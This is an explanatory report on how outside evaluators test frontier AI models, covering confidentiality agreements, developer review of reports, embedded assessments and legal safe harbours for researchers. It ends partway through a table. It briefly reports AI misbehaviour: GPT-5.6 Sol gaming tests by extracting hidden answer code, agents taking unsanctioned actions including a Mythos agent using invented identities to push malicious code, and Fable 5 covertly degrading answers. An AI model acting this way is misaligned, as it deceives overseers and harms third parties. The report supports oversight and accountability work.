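# What outside evaluators of AI models may publish: confidentiality, developer review and the credibility of findings

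## Who tests AI models from outside, and why they sign confidentiality agreements

In an external evaluation, an organisation other than the developer tests an AI model or reviews the developer's claims about its safety. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run their own safety tests before releasing a model, and since 2023 several developers have let outsiders test as well. These outside evaluators look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or planning laboratory work with dangerous viruses, and for signs that a model deceives the people who run it.

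Outside evaluators need the developer's permission to test a model before its public release (pre-deployment evaluation), because the developer controls access to it. That permission comes with a contract, which normally includes a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) that bars the evaluator from revealing whatever the contract defines as confidential. The contract often also lets the developer read the evaluator's report before publication. The terms agreed before testing therefore partly determine what the public learns about the model.

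### The organisations

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Its funding comes from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but the companies do give it a large amount of free access to their models. Evaluators need that access to test a model before its release. Of the fifteen evaluation reports that METR lists between March 2023 and September 2026, twelve came from partnerships with the developer. The other three cover the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR could test without the developers' consent because anyone could download them.

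Apollo Research, which started in 2023, concentrates on deception. It described its focus as "deceptively aligned" AI, meaning systems that appear to share their developers' aims while pursuing others (Apollo Research, 2024). SecureBio, a nonprofit, works on biological risk and built the Virology Capabilities Test, one of the outside benchmarks OpenAI drew on for its GPT-5 model. Irregular, a commercial security company, also assessed GPT-5. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, and never makes payment depend on the results, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Some assessors, including METR, decline the offer.

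Governments also test AI models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks worldwide. The UK AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to it. The institute released its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026). Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards, and some of the testing can take place in classified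 settings.

Government testers have their own reasons for secrecy. The British technology trade association techUK (2024) reported that the UK institute would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, and would publish only selected results, with limits on proprietary and national security material.

### One engagement, from contract to report

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of summer 2026, followed the usual course for outside testing. METR (2026) carried it out under what it called a "standard NDA".

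OpenAI then gave METR access through an API, which let METR's software send tasks to the model and collect its answers while the model stayed on OpenAI's computers. METR could use the final version and a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. OpenAI supplied a technical setup guide and updated answers to a METR questionnaire about risk as well.

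Secrecy at this stage is partly office routine. METR (2026) says it gives every unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. Only the researchers on an evaluation may see the model's outputs, and the developer's name is also kept secret.

METR tested Sol on a suite of software tasks that it uses to estimate a model's "time horizon", which is roughly how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before the model fails half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and excluding the attempts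 that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement. A reader who saw only one of the three estimates would be badly misled, so control over how a report explains its data can matter as much as permission to publish the data.

Evaluators share findings with the developer in private while there is still time to act on them, and OpenAI says that outside input helps inform its deployment decisions. OpenAI also gave METR Sol's scores on other benchmarks and told it about incidents of misbehaviour inside the company. METR relied partly on the scores when it concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, and partly on the incidents when it judged that OpenAI would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. This information improved the evaluation but left METR less free to publish its findings, because a conclusion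 that rests on confidential information falls under the NDA.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's draft before it was published, a step called prepublication review. METR called such checks "very reasonable", since an evaluator can reveal a trade secret by accident. It described an informal understanding that OpenAI would look for confidentiality problems and would not judge conclusions about safety, and it reported that the review had not changed its conclusions, takeaways or tone. But this understanding was not binding. METR told readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so they should not mistake the evaluation for "robust formal oversight".

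METR's report is dated 26 June 2026, and OpenAI published its own account on 9 July in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards, and it often summarises what outsiders found. Apollo Research, which had tested Sol and some pre-release versions for strategic deception and sabotage, lists this card among the system cards on its page *Scheming research*. The public can therefore learn about an evaluation from both the evaluator and the developer, or only from the developer. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI wrote that it reports outside findings in system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves the choice to OpenAI.

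OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of outside work, which differ in how much the outsiders can say publicly. In an independent evaluation, such as METR's, the outside team uses its own methods and reaches its own claim, which it may publish after review. In a methodology review, outsiders examine the developer's tests without repeating them. OpenAI used this for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, after retraining it to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organisations outside the big laboratories have the equipment to run that experiment. Over several weeks the reviewers saw the results and recommended changes, and OpenAI recorded which ones it adopted and why it rejected the rest. The narrowest kind is expert probing. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, specialists tried their own biological scenarios on a version that refuses nothing, then rated in a survey how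 much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. Their answers fed into OpenAI's assessment and appeared in its system cards. The public learns what methodology reviewers and survey respondents think mainly from documents that OpenAI writes.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts outside testing by purpose: confirming the developer's results, testing the model by different methods, or supplying expertise the developer lacks. Only the second requires evaluators to have a method of their own. "Third-party testing" can refer to any of the three, so readers can't judge how much weight to give the phrase without knowing which kind of work took place.

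### What confidentiality protects, and what it costs

The Frontier Model Forum names training data and model weights as things a developer could lose. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who had them could run the model. The Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need, and warns that detailed documentation of safeguards could help someone defeat them. Evaluators also often work with models whose safeguards have been removed, and a transcript in which such a model gives usable instructions for a weapon would be dangerous no matter who published it.

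Release plans can leak in unexpected ways. METR warns its staff about calendar entries that appear on displays outside meeting rooms, and about betting on prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. Even a truthful denial can reveal something, because if an evaluator says it has no access to one company's new model and later declines to answer about another's, people may guess that it has access to the second.

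These reasons differ in how long they last. A launch date is secret only until the launch, but a training method may stay valuable for years, and a recipe for a pathogen stays dangerous indefinitely. A reason for confidentiality during testing therefore may not justify it afterwards.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, shows how confidentiality can limit what the public learns. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted (removed before publication) most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, and on some views of AI risk it is a safety reason as well as a commercial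 one. But METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside experts who might have interpreted it differently could not examine it.

Even so, the published part had consequences. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI unaided, and some people in the field called for new regulation. If METR's findings had stayed private, Anthropic would have known what METR thought, but legislators would not. When nothing is published, outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed an evaluation, failed it or never had one. Sunak argued for outside testers by saying that "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework." Outside testers who are not allowed to publish their results solve only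 part of that problem.

### From informal pilots to embedded assessors

The arrangement began informally in early 2023, when the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 system card that the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the version released to the public, which had improvements relevant to the abilities being tested. Because some people took METR for an auditor, it explained in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that the work consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations and that neither model should be considered "audited". All of the work was under NDA, and METR wrote that "we didn't have any right or responsibility to disclose our findings". No one had formally expected the results to influence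 deployment either.

The work then became routine. Between August 2024 and August 2025, METR issued eight reports on evaluations in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. The terms became public more slowly. On 19 November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers and said that it reviews and approves their publications. METR's report on the model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, published the same day, opened with a note that OpenAI had required this approval.

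By then the larger complaint was that outside testing came too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) recounts that outsiders often received a model in its final form shortly before release. Some of the worst risks can arise earlier, when a company uses an unfinished model internally. In 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Apollo Research argued that testing the final version could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

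In September 2026 leading AI companies promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access to training, testing and deployment. Apollo Research welcomed the pledge in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) but warned that its effect would depend on how it was implemented. Later that month OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. The principles would give developers time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

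The first agreements followed on 16 November, when OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work with a developer's internal systems, staff and records, often on its premises. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce agreed to a six-week assessment starting in early December.

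How close this comes to an employee's access is disputed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but said the programme fell short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Transluce, one of the participants, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff will still see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but under the agreement they may not publish their results on it.

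## Choosing between contracted testing before release and independent research after it

An outside evaluator can avoid the developer's review of its draft by waiting until the model is public. Once a company sells access to a model or releases its weights, anyone can test it and write about the results without signing an NDA. But an evaluator that waits sees less of the system and publishes its findings after people have started using the model. Government institutes also test models before release, under voluntary agreements with developers, and weigh national security as well as trade secrets when they decide what to publish.

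METR has evaluated models both with and without their developers' involvement, and its public list labels each evaluation "Partnership" or "No company involvement". In early 2025 it alternated between the two: a partnership report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 (31 January), a study of DeepSeek-V3 without company involvement (12 February), a partnership report on GPT-4.5 (27 February) and a second DeepSeek study without company involvement (5 March). It has listed no evaluation without company involvement since June 2025. Readers can see from the label whether the developer took part, but they have to open the report to find out whether METR tested before release and who could change the draft.

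### What the developer's cooperation adds

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, sets out what a good test requires. The institute wants both the version of the model meant for the public and a "helpful only" version, which follows instructions without the usual training to refuse harmful ones. It also wants to switch safeguards on and off, fine-tune the model, and talk regularly with the developer's own testers, who can share internal results and techniques for getting the best performance. An ordinary customer gets little of this, and without it an evaluator can't easily tell what a determined attacker could get out of the model.

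Time matters as much as access. The institute's automated tests run in a few days, but checking and reporting the results bring the total to one to two weeks. Its deepest tier, in which specialists probe the model at length and volunteers may attempt tasks with the model's help, can take several weeks. A developer that gives access only ten days before launch therefore rules out the deepest work, even if its publication terms are generous.

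A contract can also protect the evaluator's secrets. If test questions leak, a developer could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and later scores would mean little. The institute therefore wants developers to guarantee that they will not log its tests. Anthropic required all users of Claude Fable 5, its new public model, to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. In June 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation on those terms, as DeepLearning.AI's newsletter reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

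In exchange for access, evaluators accept limits on what they publish, and these limits vary a great deal. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies received a draft one week before publication "as a notice rather than a request for approval", and METR made small edits in response. Although the companies had no right of approval, METR had offered them a "silent exit option", and it left out some supporting details without marking each omission in the text.

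### How government institutes treat publication

The UK institute published its first results in May 2024, covering five leading models that it called red, purple, green, blue and yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that readers could not learn the models' names or whether the institute had tested the latest versions. The results could give policymakers some idea of the general state of the technology, but customers could not use them to choose a model, and no company had to answer for a bad score.

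By summer 2026 the institute was naming models even when the results were embarrassing. In 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July, it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents, 17 by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. One Mythos agent tried and failed to slip malicious code into a real open-source project, inventing online identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the institute had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which screen requests for help with hacking, so the results don't describe ordinary use. Even so, the episode shows that a voluntary agreement can produce critical findings about named products, from tests that an ordinary customer could not have run.

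However, the public has no right to such findings. The institute had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In January 2026 the minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked in Parliament whether it had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. He replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it tests, because of commercial and security sensitivities, and that the institute aims to publish "where possible" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Six months later, without any change in the law, Narayan told Parliament that the institute had received early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

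The American agreements give outsiders less information. CAISI signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. When NIST announced the newer agreements in May 2026, it mentioned sharing information, improving products and informing the government, but did not commit to publishing. Officials from across government can join the evaluations and give feedback through a national security taskforce. The main readers of CAISI's work are therefore in government.

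Voluntary agreements also have no standard terms. Access differs widely between countries, companies and individual deals, and there is no common framework for granting or revoking it, according to *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, Compare the Cloud's summary of work by a British defence think tank.

### Testing without permission

Independent researchers have the most freedom when they can download a model's weights. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers favoured Meta's Llama 2 partly because they could attack it on their own computers, with no account for Meta to close. Llama 2's licence still ended a user's right to the model if the user relied on its outputs in intellectual property litigation.

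Researchers who test a closed model, one whose weights the developer does not release, are customers and must accept the terms of service. In 2024 the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of what safety researchers do, such as "jailbreaking" a model (tricking it into ignoring its safeguards). Companies often tolerated this work, but they could stop it at will. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who reported that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". The artist received no warning or refund and lost hundreds of dollars. Losing an account can also end a researcher's other projects on the same model.

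Lawsuits are a rarer but more expensive danger. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue over unauthorised access to its computers, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue people who get around technical protections on copyrighted work. It is unclear how far either law applies to attacks on AI models, but when OpenAI asked a court to dismiss the *New York Times* copyright suit, it argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would stop seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. That policy does not bind companies, and it may not help someone who studies racial bias or bad medical advice. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking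 Policy Council, a group that works on security law, called for the law to cover such non-security research explicitly.

It is hard to say how much research these risks have prevented. Longpre and colleagues drew on informal conversations among themselves and other evaluators, and acknowledged that this left out people who had avoided the research for fear of liability, the group most important to count.

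### The DeWitt clause

Software companies had found a more direct way to control independent testing decades earlier. In 1982 David DeWitt, an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin, tested several databases with two colleagues, Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill, and published results showing that Oracle's product was very slow. DeWitt recalled in an interview for *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (Dyck, 2002) that Larry Ellison, Oracle's head, rang the chair of DeWitt's department and said "You have to fire this guy". The university kept DeWitt. Oracle responded with a licence term that barred users from publishing benchmark results, and most other database vendors eventually copied it, according to Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021). IBM still had no such term in 2002.

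Some versions allow publication with the vendor's consent. Microsoft's licence for SQL Server, as quoted in Brent Ozar's *The DeWitt Clause*, requires "prior written approval" before a user discloses a benchmark result. Every customer therefore needs Microsoft's approval, including those who received no special access or confidential information in return.

The DeWitt clause has discouraged testing as well as publication. Some people don't bother to run a benchmark that they can't publish, according to Cube's *DeWitt Clause, or Can You Benchmark a Database*. Others publish comparisons of anonymous systems, so buyers can't tell which system got which result, much like readers of the UK institute's colour-coded results.

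The database vendor Databricks dropped its DeWitt clause in 2021 after publishing a benchmark in which it did well and its rival Snowflake did badly. Its new licence lets anyone publish results about Databricks, provided that Databricks may publish results about them. The database blog Small Datum (2021) compared this to "copyleft", the open-source rule that people who reuse code must share their own on the same terms. These terms suit competitors better than AI evaluators, who usually have no rival product to test. Evaluators can learn more from Snowflake, which replied that anyone could sign up, spend about $300 and repeat its result. When strangers can check a finding that cheaply, they need not rely on the tester's reputation or the vendor's goodwill.

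A researcher who plans to study a released model should check its terms for limits on both testing and publishing. The AI terms that Longpre and colleagues reviewed mostly restricted how people could test, but a DeWitt clause restricts what they can publish about the results.

### Safe harbours and flaw reports

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies voluntarily offer researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who follow its published rules for reporting flaws. It would treat their work as authorised under the computer fraud law, make no claim against them for getting around technical protections, and waive any terms of service that forbid the research. The technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts by requiring an independent and timely review of applications for access, an open appeals process,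 and the return of wrongly suspended accounts.

In return, researchers would have to test only the systems covered by the policy, avoid harming users, protect private data and report vulnerabilities promptly. They would also have to keep the details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company would have time to fix a flaw but could not suppress the finding indefinitely, as it could if it had the right to approve publication.

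Criminals could pose as researchers to gain legal protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes that protection depend on what someone actually did, judged afterwards, so anyone who broke the rules would lose it. The choice of judge is therefore very important. Meta and Anthropic at the time reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a person had acted in good faith, which gave little comfort to a researcher with an embarrassing result. Deciding which accounts to suspend is harder, because a company has to tell researchers from attackers while the suspicious requests are still coming in. The paper suggests that universities or nonprofits vet researchers beforehand, or that outsiders review suspensions. Because no company can waive the criminal law, the paper also calls for government guidelines and, where needed, legislation.

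A researcher who is safe from a lawsuit may still not know whom to tell about a flaw. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said at the 2024 workshop that a flaw in a model's API can affect every business that builds on it, and that there is no settled procedure for warning them all. Flaws also tend to recur in similar models from different developers. In response, Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, presented a standard form for describing the flaw, how to reproduce it and how often the bad output appears. A central organisation would send the report to every affected company and, after a delay, to the public. They also urged developers to pay for reports of safety flaws, since existing reward schemes often covered only security.

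Developers have adopted some of this. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the 2024 proposal, though its authors thought the scope was still ambiguous. Around the turn of 2025, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* also invited safety researchers to apply for access to the company's next models. Longpre and colleagues had warned that such programmes tend to favour people with connections to the developer. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

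The security company HackerOne (2026) then published a safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. Those that do promise to treat good-faith testing as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers whom third parties sue. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic as a customer but does not name any company that has adopted the framework. It also does not mention account suspension, the risk that researchers had met most often in practice. Before starting work, a researcher should therefore check whether the developer's current policy covers safety as well as security, and whether it protects the researcher's account.

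### Safeguards that look like lack of ability

Legal protection does not guarantee that a researcher is measuring the model's real abilities. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card. One paragraph disclosed that the model would deliberately weaken its answers when it detected requests related to cutting-edge AI development, and that this would be "not visible to the user". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that researchers were furious. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science".

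Hidden limits of this kind can ruin an experiment. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Fable can help build the systems that train large AI models, and the model writes poor code. The model may be bad at the task, or the safeguard may have made its code worse by design. More trials won't show which explanation is right, because the safeguard can affect every trial. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic from all users, but someone measuring the ability to do AI research would send the very requests that the safeguard was meant to catch.

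Anthropic apologised and announced that it would make the safeguard visible. It explained that a robust visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it for weaknesses, whereas a hidden one can be aimed more narrowly and wrongly blocks fewer requests. That is a real engineering consideration, but a hidden safeguard leaves a researcher unable to interpret a failure. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that, under the new policy, Anthropic would openly send flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and give developers using the API a reason for each refusal.

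Visible safeguards also distort test results, though evaluators can at least report the effect. Fable already screened questions about biology and cybersecurity openly, and the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93 per cent and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable refused. When Vals counted refusals as failures, Fable scored 56 per cent and ranked 94th. Vals's overall index fell only from 75.14 to 74.92, so a reader who saw only the index would have missed the problem.

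Both scores on the science test are correct. The lower one shows what a user gets from Fable alone, and the higher one shows what a user gets from the two models together. Testing Fable without safeguards requires Anthropic's cooperation, and the result would describe a version the public can't use. Anthropic can also adjust the safeguards at any time, so independent evaluators need to report the test date and the number of refusals.

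Researchers can also lose access to a released model. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models for everyone until 1 July because it could not verify users' nationality quickly enough. Independent researchers in the middle of a study had to stop, whereas they could have kept running an open-weight model on their own computers.

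### Matching the route to the question

An evaluator can combine contracted and independent testing so that its public results do not depend on confidential access. It can first run its tests on models that are already public and publish the method and scores. The UK institute builds its baselines on public models, and it writes its methods and a draft report before it receives a new model. The evaluator then tests the unreleased model under contract. After launch, it repeats the tests through an ordinary account and reports those results separately, without using anything it learned under the NDA. The contract must allow this, so the evaluator should settle the point before signing. The repeat tests cannot replace tests run with the safeguards off, but they give the public something to check even if the developer blocks publication of the contracted results.

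| Question | Suitable route | What the evaluator can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model do serious harm without its safeguards, and should the developer delay its release? | Contract, or a government institute | What the agreement allows, often after the developer's review |
| Does answering the question require classified information? | Government institute | What the institute chooses to release, which may be nothing |
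| Is the developer's own use of an unreleased model safe? | Contract with access to internal systems and staff | What the agreement allows; outsiders have no public version on which to repeat the test |
| What do ordinary users get, including refusals? | Independent research through an ordinary account | Everything, if the terms of service permit the tests and contain no DeWitt clause |
| What could someone do with downloadable weights? | Independent research on a local copy | Everything, subject to the licence and to care with dangerous details |
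| Does one flaw affect several companies' models? | Independent research, with reports to each company | The finding at once or after an agreed delay, usually 90 days |
| Does a developer's claim about a new model hold up after launch? | Contracted tests first, then the same tests on the public version | The later results without the developer's approval; the earlier ones as the contract allows |

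## Defining what is confidential and for how long

An evaluator that tests a model under contract may publish freely only what falls outside the contract's definition of confidential information. The most detailed public example of such a definition comes from OpenAI, whose November 2025 post on external testing includes three passages from its agreements with outside testers. These "illustrative excerpts", as OpenAI calls them, omit text and leave some terms undefined, so the full contracts may contain clauses that change their effect.

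The passages also appear to come from more than one template. Two call the evaluator the "Supplier", which performs services for OpenAI. The third uses "Researcher" and "Receiving Party", and lists exceptions to duties that the appendix does not reproduce. The supplier and researcher terms differ on whether an evaluator needs OpenAI's consent to publish results from a model that anyone can use.

### What counts as confidential

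The supplier terms protect any information about OpenAI that the evaluator obtains through the work, including its finances, customers, technology and research. The excerpt doesn't require OpenAI to mark the information as secret, so an engineer's remark on a call is protected just as a technical report is. The evaluator may use the information only to perform its services for OpenAI, so it could break the contract without disclosing anything. For example, it might learn from OpenAI how a safeguard fails and then build a test of another company's model around the same weakness.

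The definition also includes the "Supplier Work Product". The excerpts don't define this term, but it presumably means the scores, transcripts and analysis that the evaluator produces. The evaluator's own findings are therefore confidential from the moment it makes them. A clause on research publications gives the evaluator a limited right to use them for research, academic publication and education. Depending on the agreement, the evaluator either "retains" this right or OpenAI "licenses back" the work, and the second wording implies that OpenAI owns the findings.

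Evaluators may publish only if the use is not commercial, it does not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission, and OpenAI approves the publication in writing. The approval requirement lets OpenAI block an entire report, not just remove secrets from it. The noncommercial condition is easy for a nonprofit such as METR to meet, but harder for a company that sells security testing, because its published reports also advertise its services. The excerpt does not explain what counts as commercial use.

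The terms of the agreement are also confidential. An evaluator bound by this clause cannot show readers what it signed, so readers cannot tell whether the developer could block the conclusions or only remove trade secrets. OpenAI eased this problem by publishing the excerpts, which evaluators can now quote as public information, but the rest of the contract remains secret. To avoid this, an evaluator can ask for the right to publish the clauses on access, payment, review and publication.

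### A model's status on the publication date

The supplier terms give special protection to "Non-Public Models" and everything the evaluator learns by using them. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the evaluator's "proposed publication date", regardless of when the evaluator tested it. If an evaluator tests a model in April and OpenAI releases it in May, the results are protected if the proposed publication date is in April but not if it is in June. The evaluator can therefore write its report before the launch and propose a date after it. If the launch slips past that date, the evaluator has to move the date or ask permission to disclose information about an unreleased model.

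The definition treats "versions and snapshots" of a model separately, which matters because evaluators often test several. OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints of GPT-5.5 as well as the final candidates for launch, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Releasing the final version does not make the checkpoints public. A variant that OpenAI trained not to refuse any request, and never sells, stays non-public permanently.

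Even a small change can create a new version. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro between its final safety tests and the release. If a contract with OpenAI's definition had covered that model, results from the earlier version might have stayed confidential after the launch. An evaluator should record the exact version behind each result and ask the developer to confirm in writing which version it released.

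Once OpenAI releases a model, an evaluator's results no longer concern a non-public model. Under the supplier terms, however, they are still the evaluator's work product, and OpenAI must still approve any publication. The researcher terms are less restrictive. They exempt information in a noncommercial research or academic publication if OpenAI has approved it in writing or, without approval, if it results from a version that OpenAI has made generally available.

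OpenAI's description of its practice doesn't exactly match either set of terms. In the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that evaluators may publish without approval if they test the deployed model independently, but need prior approval to publish results from testing before release. It gave essentially the same answer in 2026. If an evaluator tests the final version a week before launch, the wording of the researcher terms would allow them to publish the result once that version is generally available, but OpenAI's survey answer would still require approval. The contract would normally decide, but an evaluator is better off if the contract states whether results obtained before release can be published without approval from release day.

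### The exceptions

Both sets of terms exempt information that becomes public through no fault of the evaluator, that the evaluator already had, or that it rightfully receives from someone else. The evaluator has to prove what it already had, so it should store dated copies of its test questions, methods and baseline results before the developer shares anything. Without these copies, it may struggle to show that a test it wrote years ago is not part of the work it did for OpenAI.

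The exception for public information covers only what has become public. If a system card gives a model's score on the evaluator's test, the evaluator can repeat the score but cannot publish the transcripts behind it. The exception is harder to apply to leaks. If a newspaper reports a rumour about an unreleased model, the public does not know whether it is true, so an evaluator that confirms it discloses new information.

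The researcher terms contain two further exceptions. The first covers information that the evaluator's staff develop independently, if those staff "have had no access" to OpenAI's confidential information. A large organisation can meet this condition by keeping its teams apart, but a group of three people who all worked on the evaluation cannot. The second covers disclosures required by law or a court order, but the evaluator must still try to limit the disclosure, seek confidential treatment for it, and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. The supplier excerpts have neither exception, though the full contracts may.

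None of the published exceptions lets an evaluator disclose a finding because people are in danger. An evaluator that believes a model threatens the public could disclose this only with OpenAI's consent, under a legal duty, or under whistleblower laws, which protect some reports.

### Two years, or as long as the secret lasts

Under the researcher terms, confidentiality ends for "any information after 2 years following the disclosure thereof". The period runs separately for each piece of information, from the day OpenAI disclosed it, regardless of when the contract ends or the model is released. If OpenAI shares one document at the start of a four-month engagement and another at the end, the first stops being confidential four months before the second.

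This rule is hard to apply to the evaluator's own results, because the evaluator calculated them itself and nobody disclosed them to it. The two years might start when OpenAI gave the evaluator access to the model, or when the model produced the outputs. A cautious evaluator would count from the later date, and a well-drafted contract would specify the start date.

A trade secret is, broadly, information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes care to protect. Under the researcher terms, it stays confidential "for as long as it is a trade secret", which could be decades for a training method. The excerpts do not require OpenAI to identify its trade secrets, so an evaluator that wants to publish a detail from a briefing two years later must either ask OpenAI or guess whether the detail is a trade secret. The evaluator could avoid guessing by having the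 developer label trade secrets when it shares them, or by setting a deadline for the developer to answer when asked.

The supplier excerpts contain no time limit. Unless another clause supplies one, the evaluator's findings remain confidential indefinitely.

Even two years is a long time in this field. OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol less than a year apart. A finding that evaluators can publish only after two years can still help researchers who study how the technology developed, but it comes too late for customers and for officials deciding how to respond to a launch.

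### A worked example

Suppose that on 1 March 2026 OpenAI gives an evaluator access to a new model, a variant without safeguards, and the raw reasoning traces of both. The same day, OpenAI answers a questionnaire about its internal monitoring. The evaluator finishes its tests in April. OpenAI releases the model on 1 May but never releases the variant, and ordinary customers never see the raw traces. The evaluator wants to publish a noncommercial research report.

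Under the supplier terms, the evaluator needs OpenAI's written consent to publish any of this material, whether before or after the release on 1 May. The excerpts give no date on which this requirement ends. The evaluator can repeat something without consent only if an exception applies, for instance because OpenAI has published the same answer in a system card.

Under the researcher terms, the answer depends on the material and the date:

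| Material | Before 1 May 2026 | From 1 May 2026 to 1 March 2028 | After 1 March 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
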